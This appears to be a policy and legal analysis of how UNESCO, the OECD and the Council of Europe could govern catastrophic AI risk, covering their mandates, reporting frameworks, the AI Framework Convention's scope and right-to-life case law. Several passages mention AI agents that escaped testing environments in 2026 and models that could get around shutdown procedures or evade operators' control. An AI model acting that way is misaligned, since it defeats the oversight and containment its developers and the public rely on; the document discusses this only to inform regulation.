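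These provisions address cases where people hand decisions to a machine, such as a hospital letting software choose which patients to treat. They fit loss of control badly, because no one chooses to cede control to a system that escapes its operators. A company could also follow the rule on human determination and still cause a catastrophe, because the executives who decide to train or release a dangerous model are human.

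The recommendation does not mention weapons, military use or loss of control. It mentions "dual use" only in a list of ethical issues, and calls in general terms for governments to investigate and prevent malicious use. It also calls on states to prohibit public uses of AI that would violate human rights, but it does not specify a level of capability at which developers should stop, or create a duty to report dangerous incidents to an international body. Much of it deals with bias, gender, culture, education and the environment, which are closer to UNESCO's usual work. UNESCO's members also adopted it a year before the release of ChatGPT.

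### Why states thought UNESCO was the right forum

In November 2019 the General Conference asked for a recommendation rather than a convention. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft in 2020, and delegates from 102 member states negotiated it online the following spring. Between the two formal sessions they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021).

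Supporters argued that UNESCO was the right forum because of its almost universal membership, its long experience in the ethics of science and its attention to human rights. These are good reasons to hold a discussion there, but they do little to show what UNESCO may require of anyone. The argument from membership also had a major weakness, since the United States had left UNESCO and attended only as an observer.

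The same negotiations show where governments thought the mandate ended. Iran and a few others wanted the text to condemn unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions that a state imposes without UN authority. Most delegates replied that this was a matter of international law and security "beyond the mandate of UNESCO". Some also objected to a phrase about harmonizing national laws on AI, arguing that no international mandate existed for that, and the delegates removed it. Proposals for more references to peace, security and stability failed instead because most delegates thought the draft already covered them. Delegates would probably have objected that a proposal on military AI or a compulsory halt was also beyond the mandate, although the record does not show that anyone proposed either.

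Russia argued that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's job. Many delegates disagreed. A senior UNESCO official replied that developing tools for governments was part of the mandate, and pointed to the organization's many precedents. This was an argument from practice. Russia objected early, when an objection is most useful, and recorded its reservation, but it did not stop the work. However, the delegates had already agreed that UNESCO would assess only "interested Member States", so UNESCO gained no right to evaluate an unwilling government.

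Russia also got the words "on a voluntary basis" added, which several other delegates thought unnecessary. The draft said that serious threats to human rights might require developers to share code or datasets, but it did not say with whom. Singapore warned that such a general requirement could compromise privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The sentence stayed in the text without specifying who would receive the code or datasets. Any body that wanted to examine advanced models would have to settle that question.

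### From bioethics to neurotechnology

UNESCO gained much of its experience in the ethics of science through bioethics. It established an International Bioethics Committee in 1993, and UNESCO's member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics and human rights in 2005. Article IV(4) mentions only recommendations and conventions, so UNESCO developed the declaration as a separate form through practice. States had little reason to resist, because a declaration does not even require them to submit the text to their national authorities.

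The 2005 declaration deals with subjects such as patients' consent to treatment, and some bioethicists complained that UNESCO was entering the WHO's field. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion gives this complaint some legal support, because the judges described UN agencies as having separate sectors. But research ethics concerns science as well as health, and UNESCO claimed no authority over doctors or hospitals. In the AI recommendation, UNESCO promises to respect the mandates of other UN bodies and avoid duplicating their work. UNESCO would need to keep that promise if it took up engineered pathogens or military AI.

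UNESCO next turned to neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. The 2021 recommendation has one sentence on AI-powered neurotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. In November 2025 the General Conference adopted a separate recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

UNESCO has moved from genes to AI to brain implants by giving the same kind of advice about each. It could plausibly adopt a recommendation on catastrophic AI risk in the same way, if it presented the subject as one of research ethics and scientific responsibility. But these precedents do not help it acquire any power stronger than giving advice.

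### Readiness assessments and national law

The 2021 recommendation provides for two main follow-up tools. A readiness assessment examines whether a country has the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to apply the recommendation. An ethical impact assessment examines the likely effects of a particular AI system. UNESCO designs the methods and helps governments that want to use them.

By 2025 UNESCO counted more than 70 countries that had started or finished a readiness assessment. This is wide coverage for a voluntary program, but a government can finish an assessment without changing any law.

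Chile is the best-known case in which a UNESCO readiness assessment may have influenced national policy. It was the first country to complete one, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. But Chile already had an AI policy before the assessment, and the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, so it is hard to say how much UNESCO contributed. The evidence that these assessments change national law is therefore suggestive at best.

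Even a very successful readiness assessment would do little directly about catastrophic risk. It could usefully reveal that a country has no regulator able to evaluate an advanced model, but it does not test models. Most participating countries also have no company capable of building the most advanced models.

### The US withdrawal

On 22 July 2025 the United States notified UNESCO that it would leave. Under Article II(6) of the constitution, a notice takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so the United States remains a full member until the end of 2026. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization* (Bruce, 2025), the State Department said that membership is not in the national interest. It accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals,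 and objected to the admission of Palestine as a member.

The announcement does not mention AI. The dispute over Palestine is also older than the current administration. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that both Democratic and Republican governments have opposed the 2011 decision to admit it. The United States first left in 1984 and stayed out for two decades. It announced another withdrawal in 2017 and returned in 2023, according to *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (UN News, 2025). It may well return again, but an AI safety regime could not depend on a member whose participation changes with elections.

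UNESCO can probably bear the loss of US funding. The US share had fallen to 8 percent of the budget, and Audrey Azoulay, then director-general, said other contributions had offset the decline. The loss of reach is more serious because most of the leading AI developers are American. After the withdrawal, the US government will have no duty to submit new UNESCO recommendations to its authorities or to report on the laws that govern American AI laboratories.

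UNESCO had little power over these companies even while the United States was a member. The US government could ignore a recommendation, and the one-year deadline for submitting the AI recommendation had passed before the country rejoined in 2023. UNESCO can still deal with companies directly. In 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the recommendation's principles, and UN News reports that UNESCO plans to keep working with private partners in the United States. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop when cooperation hurts its business, and its home government will have no duty to explain why to UNESCO.

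Leaving UNESCO does not prevent a state from joining its treaties. The United States stayed in the World Heritage Convention after it left UNESCO in 1984. It could therefore join a UNESCO convention on AI that was open to non-members, although its current objections to the organization make this unlikely.

### UNESCO and the five functions

| Function | What UNESCO can do now | Score | Could implied powers raise it? |
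|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Adopt recommendations and propose conventions | Moderate | Hardly, since the written powers already cover this |
| Obtaining information | Require members to report on laws, statistics and follow-up | Weak | Slightly |
| Verifying on site | Visit only by invitation | None | No |
| Ordering a halt | Recommend one | None | No |
| Updating rules quickly | Revise recommendations at sessions held every two years | Weak | Yes, but only for advice |

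The score for information could rise a little because UNESCO already has a relevant written power. Article VIII requires members to report on laws, regulations and statistics relating to their "educational, scientific and cultural institutions and activities", when and how the General Conference decides. The Conference could reasonably treat an AI laboratory as a scientific institution and ask each member how it regulates these laboratories or how many of their staff work on safety. This would be a generous reading of an express power, which courts accept more readily than a new power. The reporting duty would still not cover a company's confidential test results, because these are neither laws nor statistics in any ordinary sense.

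UNESCO could also update its advice faster. The AI recommendation took two years from the Conference's request to its adoption, long enough for several generations of AI models to come out. The Conference can meet in extraordinary session, set up technical committees, and delegate powers to the Executive Board, a group of 58 member states that meets at least four times in two years. The Conference could let a committee revise technical guidance on testing every few months, subject to the Board's approval. This would be fairly safe legally because it is an internal arrangement, but the revised guidance would still not be binding.

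Implied powers would be much harder to use for verification or a halt. An implied power to enter a laboratory would conflict with the bar on intervening in domestic matters, and UNESCO has no written power to issue commands, so a court would have none to extend. A state that objected could also invoke Article XIV, which sends disputes about the constitution's meaning to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal, as the General Conference decides.

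States could get more from UNESCO by agreeing to a separate treaty. UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping in sport has a quick procedure for changing its list of banned substances. A change takes effect unless two thirds of the parties object within 45 days, although a party can refuse to apply it. A UNESCO treaty on AI could use the same procedure to update technical safety rules, and it could provide for inspections if states agreed to them.

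Amending UNESCO's constitution would probably take longer. An amendment that creates new obligations needs approval by two thirds of the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of the member states. In 1995 the Conference voted to make members give 24 months' notice before leaving, and classified this as a new obligation. The amendment had not entered into force when UNESCO published the 2022 edition of its constitution, 27 years later.

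## What can the OECD do about catastrophic AI risk?

Unlike UNESCO, the OECD can adopt decisions that legally bind its members, as long as no member votes against them. It has used this power for chemical safety but not for AI. Its work on AI so far consists of advice, voluntary reporting by companies, and information about harmful incidents.

### What the convention allows

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) sets economic aims, such as growth, employment, financial stability and world trade. To pursue them, members agreed to steps such as using their resources efficiently, encouraging research and reducing obstacles to trade. The convention does not mention health, safety or the environment. The clause closest to catastrophic risk is Article 2(c), in which members agree to avoid developments that "might endanger their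 economies or those of other countries". An AI catastrophe would endanger economies, but the rest of the clause deals with growth and financial stability, so the drafters probably had economic crises in mind.

Under Article 5, the OECD may take decisions that bind its members, make recommendations to them, and enter into agreements with members, other states and international organizations. The Council, on which every member sits, exercises these powers.

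Under Article 6 the Council acts "by mutual agreement of all the Members", unless they unanimously choose another method for a special case. One vote against therefore blocks a decision, while an abstention only exempts the member that abstained. The United States could block a decision on AI by voting against it. If it abstained, the decision would bind the other 37 members but not the country where most of the leading AI developers are based. Even a member that votes in favor has no duty to comply until it has completed its own constitutional procedures. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1961, it stated that the convention gave the executive branch no new power to bind the country.

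Implied powers matter less at the OECD than at UNESCO, because the OECD's convention already lets it make binding decisions on any subject that serves its aims. The convention names no court to decide whether a subject serves those aims, but a government with doubts can vote no. A unanimous decision on a new subject is therefore close to new consent from the members.

Article 3 also requires members to give the OECD the information it needs for its tasks. This duty is broader than that of UNESCO members, which mainly covers laws and statistics. However, a government cannot provide AI companies' test results if it has never asked the companies for them.

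### The AI Principles

The OECD Council used its power to make recommendations to adopt the AI Principles as part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The principles are not legally binding, though the OECD says its recommendations have "great moral force" and expects members to do their utmost to carry them out. Non-members may also adhere. By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

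The Council revised the recommendation in May 2024, partly to address safety. Under the new text, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The Council also extended the passage on human oversight to cover intentional misuse and uses the developer did not intend.

The OECD's provision on overriding AI systems fits loss of control better than anything in UNESCO's recommendation, because it applies to a system that misbehaves even if nobody chose to give it control. But it includes no test of whether an override works. A company could comply by writing a shutdown procedure without knowing whether a capable system could get around it. The OECD's recommendation also doesn't identify any capability that should prevent a model's release.

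### A definition that became law

The recommendation's most influential passage is its definition of an AI system. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An OECD committee approved the current wording on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November, partly to make clear that the recommendation covers generative AI.

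EU lawmakers were then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. The Council of Europe also used the OECD definition in its convention. Companies that sell AI in the EU must therefore follow rules whose scope depends on a definition that OECD delegates largely drafted, although their duty to comply comes entirely from EU law.

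This influence does not extend to identifying which models might cause large-scale harm, the question that matters most for catastrophic risk. The definition determines only what counts as AI, and it covers spam filters as well as the most capable language models. EU lawmakers wrote a separate test for identifying high-risk models, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

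### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large democracies with no founding treaty, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, during Japan's presidency. It then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary adoption of the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD tested a reporting system in the summer of 2024, as the US think tank Brookings recounts, and launched it in February 2025. In May 2026, the OECD introduced a simpler version, with different questions for companies that build models, build applications or use AI systems (OECD 2026).

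The OECD staff analysis *Inside AI risk management* lists seven themes that organizations report on, including how they identify and evaluate risks, how they protect their information, and how they manage incidents. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version, compared with 25 in 2025. Ten came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. But the total is a poor measure of how well the reports cover dangerous systems, because it also includes organizations such as a preparatory school in South Korea, which reported in both years, and the operator of the Paris metro, which first reported in 2026. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among more than 50 organizations that pledged in May to use the new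 version, but neither had a report on the 2026 list.

No report came from China. The eligibility rules may be part of the reason. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, only organizations in qualifying jurisdictions could take part in the pilot of the new version.

The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them. It tells organizations to leave out confidential material and does not certify that they comply with the code. The reports help outsiders compare what companies say they do, and a company may hesitate to publish a claim that its own staff know is false. But the reports do not give regulators the unpublished results of dangerous tests.

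### AI incidents

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* gives governments a shared format for describing harm that involves AI, while leaving them free to respond as they wish. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. A complete report must include those seven, but the framework does not require anyone to file a report.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. Its entries include the 2026 cases in which AI agents from several leading companies escaped their testing environments. It can record such cases only after someone discloses them.

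Better reporting would not settle when an AI incident should move from national handling to international coordination. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for this decision. The OECD could recommend such criteria under its existing powers.

### The chemical safety precedent

The best precedent for a binding OECD rule on AI is the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). Different national testing rules can force a chemical company to repeat a safety study for each country where it wants to sell. Under the decision, if a laboratory in one member country follows OECD test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical. The principles require, for example, a named director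 for each study and quality checks by people who are not involved in running it.

Suppose a German company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan. A German laboratory tests the pesticide on fish using an OECD method, and the company sends the results to the Japanese regulator. Under the decision, the regulator cannot reject the study just because it was done abroad. But it may still conclude from the same data that the pesticide is too dangerous, and it may ask for types of data that Germany does not require.

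This arrangement depends on trust in foreign laboratories, so in 1989 the OECD adopted another act requiring members to set up national systems of laboratory inspections and study audits. The OECD evaluates these systems, and members need not accept data from a country whose system it hasn't evaluated. When a non-member wants to join the arrangement, three experts visit the country and report on how well its authorities monitor laboratories.

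The system has lasted, and the OECD estimated in 2019 that it saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. It now covers over 160 test methods, and governments have amended them almost every year. Since 2018, a committee has been able to make these technical changes without going back to the Council.

The legal basis is as useful a precedent as the system itself. The convention doesn't task the OECD with protecting health or the environment, so the Council relied mainly on the clauses about using resources efficiently and removing obstacles to trade. A year later, the Council went beyond trade in test data. According to OECD's *Legal Acts / Standards*, a 1982 decision provides that members should have enough information about a new chemical to assess its hazards before it goes on the market. The OECD still uses its power to bind members. In June 2023, it adopted a new act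 on chemical accidents that is part binding decision and part recommendation.

### Could a decision cover AI safety evaluations?

On the same legal basis, the Council could probably require members to accept one another's AI safety evaluations. A developer that releases a model in 30 countries might otherwise face 30 separate evaluations, which would waste scarce expertise and obstruct trade. The principle of speciality would not be a serious obstacle, because AI models are products that members trade and the OECD has worked on AI policy since 2016. The convention does not exclude tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but these would be harder to include because governments may want to keep the methods and results secret.

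A greater difficulty is that few AI test methods are reliable enough to make compulsory. The OECD guest post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026) points out that a model's behavior in controlled evaluations does not always predict its behavior after release. A pesticide is also the same substance in Berlin and Tokyo, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools the week after a test, so regulators might have to accept outdated evidence.

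A decision could reduce this danger by letting acceptance lapse when the developer changes the model, or letting a regulator with specific doubts repeat a test. But each exception would reduce the savings that justify the decision. The OECD would do better to start with the parts of an evaluation that are easier to standardize, such as how testers keep records, protect their independence and report failures.

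Mutual acceptance would also not oblige anyone to test a model. A member with no law on AI testing would have no assessment in which to use foreign data. The Council could address this with a decision modeled on the one from 1982, requiring information about a model's dangers before its release. That decision would still not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally, because the company never releases it. The Council could extend the duty to training, but trade and duplicate testing would then be much weaker grounds for the decision, and the Council would probably have to rely on Article 2(c).

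### China and the criticism of a rich countries' club

China is not an OECD member. The OECD (2012) describes it as one of five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. It could join only if the Council unanimously invited it. An OECD decision on AI would therefore not bind the Chinese government, although Chinese companies would have to follow members' national rules when selling in those countries. Members might also resist costly limits on their own developers if Chinese competitors did not face them.

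Non-members can join some OECD systems of rules. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have fully joined the chemical data system, but China has not. China supported general principles on AI in June 2019, when G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed a set drawn from the OECD's. It would be much harder to persuade China to accept binding tests and have foreign experts evaluate its inspectors.

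Critics object that the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, writes rules that others end up having to follow. Taxation is the best-known example. In 2023 African governments, after complaining that the OECD's process did not give them an equal say, led a successful effort in the General Assembly to start work on a UN tax convention. The chemical system has a milder form of this imbalance. A country that has joined provisionally must accept data from OECD members, but members do not have to accept that country's data until it has passed its evaluation.

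Defenders of the OECD can reply that its members include Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Türkiye, that non-members choose whether to adhere to its instruments, and that 38 governments can agree on technical details more easily than 190. They can also argue that a body regulating AI developers mainly needs the states where those developers are based. These arguments are reasonable for test methods, which any country may ignore, but weaker for decisions about how much risk is acceptable, since a catastrophe could harm people in countries that had no vote.

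### The OECD and the five functions

| Function | What the OECD can do now | Score | Could implied powers raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Make recommendations, or bind members if none votes against | Fairly strong | Hardly, since the written powers are already broad |
| Obtaining information | Rely on members' duty to inform it, and publish voluntary company reports | Moderate | Slightly |
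| Verifying on site | Evaluate national inspectors, where members have agreed to this | Weak | No |
| Ordering a halt | Adopt a decision that no member opposes | Very weak | No |
| Updating rules quickly | Let a committee revise technical rules | Moderate | Little need, since the Council can already delegate |

The score for updating reflects what the OECD can do when its members want to move quickly, as they did with the definition of AI. The normal pace is slower, and the committee responsible for the AI recommendation does not have to report on it again until 2029.

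The OECD Council could conceivably adopt a legally binding decision that requires every member to forbid the training of certain AI models. If all 38 governments agreed, none could easily complain that the convention did not allow it. But any member with a large AI industry could block the decision by voting against it. The convention also provides no inspectors to check compliance and no penalty for a breach, and a government that changed its mind could leave the OECD on twelve months' notice.

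## What can the Council of Europe do about catastrophic AI risk?

The Council of Europe sponsored the first binding treaty on AI, and its European Court of Human Rights issues judgments that bind all 46 member states. UNESCO and the OECD have nothing comparable. But the treaty is not yet in force and excludes much of the research and all of the military work that could produce a dangerous system. The court can hold a government responsible for failing to protect life, but it is much better at judging past failures than at preventing new ones.

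### What the Statute allows

The Council of Europe doesn't need an implied competence to work on AI safety, because its founding treaty, the *Statute* (1949), covers fields that include science, law and human rights. Article 1 sets the aim of "greater unity" among the members, to protect their common ideals and help their economic and social progress. Members pursue this aim through discussion, agreements and common action in those fields.

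The Council of Europe has modest powers. Its Committee of Ministers, in which each member's government has one vote, can draw up conventions for states to join, recommend policies, and ask governments what they did about the recommendations. The Committee can bind members only on the Council's internal organization. Under Article 20, a recommendation requires unanimity among those voting, although since 1994 governments have informally agreed not to insist on this.

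Article 1(d) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the Council's scope. According to Forde (2021), in *Council of Europe at 72*, the drafters wanted the clause to separate the Council's work from that of other new organizations, leave military policy to the new alliances, and reassure neutral states that did not want to join a military body. When Winston Churchill used the Council's parliamentary assembly to call for a European army in 1950, the Committee of Ministers replied that defense was outside the organization's scope.

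Practice has since narrowed the exclusion. The Council now regularly deals with human rights in wars and occupied territories, and in 2005 its members formally committed to working for political solutions to unresolved conflicts. A 1993 attempt to revise the Statute failed, though it might have softened the defense clause slightly. Forde thinks practice has made a revision unnecessary, but adds that weapons, alliances and military spending remain largely taboo. The Council could therefore probably examine whether an army's use of AI respects the right to life, but it would find it very hard to set safety standards for military AI systems.

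### How the defense limit reached the AI convention

The drafters of the 2024 Framework Convention on AI copied the defense exclusion into Article 3(4). The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the wording comes from the Statute and that the convention deals only with "questions pertaining to the mandate of the Council of Europe". The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, but it is good evidence of what the drafters intended.

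The Statute did not strictly require the states to exclude defense from the treaty. A treaty binds states through fresh consent, so they could have agreed on a wider text in another forum. But they negotiated in a Council committee, which the Committee of Ministers had told to build on the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Non-members such as the United States and Japan took part as observers and signed the treaty, including its defense exclusion.

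### What the convention covers

The Framework Convention applies to activities at any stage of an AI system's "lifecycle" if they could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters' examples include planning and design, model building, testing, and retirement. The convention therefore covers training a model, unless a later clause excludes it.

Public authorities have the strictest duties. Each party must apply the whole convention to the AI activities of its public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that trains a model under a contract with a health ministry.

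For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, those measures may be administrative or even voluntary, so a government might satisfy the clause with an industry agreement. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Norway, like the EU, has declared that it will apply the main obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

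Article 3(2) lets a party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and the convention still covers any other uses of a dual-use system. But the convention has no court that could reject a government's claim that a private laboratory's work protects national security. That claim will be easier to make as governments come to regard the most capable models as strategic assets.

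Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", except for testing or similar activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters intended that if a developer later makes the system available, its design and development should in principle comply too, but the training would be over by then.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

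Suppose the convention is in force and a company in a participating country trains a model that can help design a pathogen. The company never sells the model, but its own researchers use it to write software and develop the next model.

| Clause | Application to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1), general scope | Training and use are lifecycle activities, and help with a biological attack would endanger lives | Covered |
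| Article 3(1)(a), public authorities | The company is not acting for the government | Does not apply |
| Article 3(1)(b), private actors | The country must address the risk, in the way it has declared | Applies, with duties that vary by country |
| Article 3(2), national security | The work is commercial, though the government might claim a security interest | Probably no exemption |
| Article 3(3), research | The company has not released the model, but its staff use it | Unclear |
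| Article 3(4), national defense | The model has no military role | No exclusion |

The result depends mainly on whether the company has "made available for use" a model that only its staff can use. The drafters did not define the phrase in their commentary on Article 3. The equally authentic French text, "rendus disponibles à l'utilisation", also does not specify who the users must be.

The company could argue that making a system available means supplying it to somebody else. The explanatory report gives this argument some support, since it lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as one lifecycle stage, before deployment and operation. On this reading, the company's training and research remain outside the convention as long as it keeps the model to itself.

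A regulator could reply that employees are users too. The convention refers to availability for use, without mentioning the public or a market. Its purpose is to protect people from the effects of AI, and a system that staff rely on every day can have serious effects. Even if "available" meant available to outsiders, the research clause excludes only research and development, and using the model to run the company's payroll or manage its computer network would be neither.

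The regulator has the better argument once a model is in regular use. The argument is weaker if the company uses the model only to develop other models, because that use is research. Before anyone uses the model for ordinary work, the research exclusion probably covers its training. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem because it can apply to an AI system when a company puts the system into service for its own use.

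The exception for testing could still bring the company's research within the convention. If its staff test the model on computers connected to the internet, and the model could break into a hospital's network, the test clearly has the potential to interfere with people's rights. The 2026 cases in which AI agents escaped their testing environments show that this danger is real. A well-isolated test would probably not fall under the exception. Training alone is probably not "similar" to testing either, even when the model may turn out to be dangerous.

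Even if the convention applies, the company's duties depend on national law. A country with a declaration like Norway's would need measures to identify and reduce the model's risks. One with a declaration like Ukraine's could rely on looser measures, as long as they served the convention's purpose.

### Risk management and moratoria

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks from AI systems. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, and the drafters added that its duration and reversibility matter. Where appropriate, the measures must require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. According to the explanatory report, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

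Article 16 is a reasonable outline of a safety regime, but it doesn't set a level of danger that no developer may exceed. Two governments could test the same model, find the same ability to assist in a biological attack, and reach opposite conclusions about releasing it, yet both might comply with the article.

The convention does not mention loss of control by name. The closest passage is in the explanatory report's commentary on Article 15, which covers procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. The drafters wrote that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is more demanding than the OECD's provision on overriding AI systems, but it appears only in the explanatory report and concerns systems that take or inform decisions about people.

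Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides whether a use is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. The clause concerns "certain uses", so it fits a ban on a type of surveillance better than a ban on training a model. It also gives countries no way to demand that another country stop a use.

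### Reporting and information exchange

The main body under the convention will be a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Under Article 23 it may discuss problems, consider amendments and recommend interpretations. Its recommendations will not be binding, although the drafters expected parties to take them into account in good faith. The Conference could therefore recommend interpreting "available for use" to include use by a company's own staff, a useful clarification that would take little effort.

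Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public and private actors. These reports will describe laws and policies, so a government could file a complete one without knowing what the most capable model on its territory can do.

Article 25 is more promising. It requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. This duty still applies despite the research exclusion. If a government learned that an unreleased model could evade its operators' control, it would have good reason to warn the other parties, even if the convention did not otherwise cover the model.

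But the government would first have to learn about the danger, and Article 25 does not require companies to report it. The article sets no deadline, does not define a serious incident and does not say how to protect secret information. The phrase "as appropriate" also gives a government wide discretion to say nothing, especially when disclosure would embarrass a national champion.

The convention leaves inspection to the parties. Article 26 requires each party to have one or more independent bodies with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. A country could give such a body the right to enter AI laboratories, but the convention does not require this, and no international inspector would check the result. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes with each other through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice.

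### Two years without entry into force

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed only the EU's ratification, and no other had come to light by early December. The convention needs five, including at least three from Council members, so it was still four short. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if the remaining four arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

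None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, since the EU signed on their behalf. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Switzerland's path to ratification was on the agenda of a conference in Zurich in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Until the Conference of the Parties exists, a committee of government experts looks after the convention.

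Entry into force would also not extend the convention to American laboratories. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and the present administration has shown little sign of providing the political support that ratification would require.

### Civil society's criticism and the drafters' reasons

Civil society groups objected to the national security exemption during the negotiations. ECNL, a legal group that represented the Council's Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations in the talks, presented a statement against any blanket exemption, noting that the European Convention on Human Rights has none. That convention lets states restrict some rights for national security, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The groups wanted the AI convention either to use the same test or to leave security out of the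 text, so that national courts would weigh security against rights.

After negotiators adopted the text, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists criticized it more broadly in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*. They argue that the choice over private actors makes the law unpredictable, because nobody has explained what "other appropriate measures" must contain. They add that the research exclusion removes an early check on whether a technology respects human rights, and that an earlier draft expressly covered design and development.

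The drafters had answers to some of this. They left each party flexibility in how it regulates companies because their countries have different legal systems, and they expected national approaches to develop over time. They also stressed that existing human rights law still applies to security, defense and research. This is a good answer for Council members, because people can still bring a case under the European Convention on Human Rights if a secret AI program violates their rights. It is less reassuring for people in the United States, Canada, Israel or Japan, which are outside that convention and its court.

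Politics also shaped the text. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the treaty to exclude the private sector entirely. By that account, the choice over private actors was a compromise that kept these countries in the negotiations. All four have signed the treaty, but none has ratified it, so it does not yet bind them.

The research exclusion is the hardest to defend where catastrophic risk is concerned. The drafters accept in their commentary on safe innovation that some AI risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage". Yet the convention only calls on parties to enable supervised testing environments, as appropriate, and does not oblige developers to use them. Article 3(3) also does not distinguish between small university experiments, which would have been sensible to exclude, and the training of the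 world's most capable models.

### The duty to protect life

The Council of Europe could also act through the European Convention on Human Rights, which already binds all 46 members and has no exclusion for research or national defense. Under Article 2, everyone's right to life "shall be protected by law". The European Court of Human Rights has long interpreted this as requiring governments to protect people from threats from others, including private companies.

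The closest precedent is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which arose from a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish dump in Istanbul in 1993. The explosion buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life, and especially to dangerous industrial activities. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. Turkey had failed to do so and had violated Article 2.

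Suppose a regulator receives test results showing that the company's model can help design a pathogen, does nothing, and people die in an attack that the model made possible. The victims' families would have a strong case under Article 2. They could argue that the state knew of a serious danger, had the means to reduce it and lacked proper rules. It would not matter that the company had kept the model internal, since Article 2 applies whether or not a product has been made available.

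A case brought before any harm had occurred would be much harder to win. The court normally looks for a real and imminent risk to life, and applicants must show that the failure affects them personally. Recent judgments have relaxed these requirements in some respects. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), people living near Naples complained about decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste. The court found a violation of Article 2 without proof that the pollution had made any particular applicant ill. It held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse Italy from acting, and gave the government two years to put a strategy and independent monitoring in place.

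That reasoning would help an applicant whose government says that experts disagree about AI. But the waste near Naples was already in the ground, and the court could identify the people living beside it. The evidence that an advanced model is dangerous consists of forecasts and test results, and the danger may threaten everyone about equally.

Climate change is a better parallel in that respect. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life because its rules for cutting emissions had serious gaps. It let an association of older women bring the case but rejected the complaints of four individual members, who had not shown that they were affected enough. An association might similarly argue that a country with major AI laboratories and no safety rules has failed to regulate a grave danger. However,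 the court relied in the climate case on decades of scientific reports and on targets that governments had already accepted. AI safety has no equivalent record yet, and in the Italian case the court refused to give the same special standing to associations complaining about waste.

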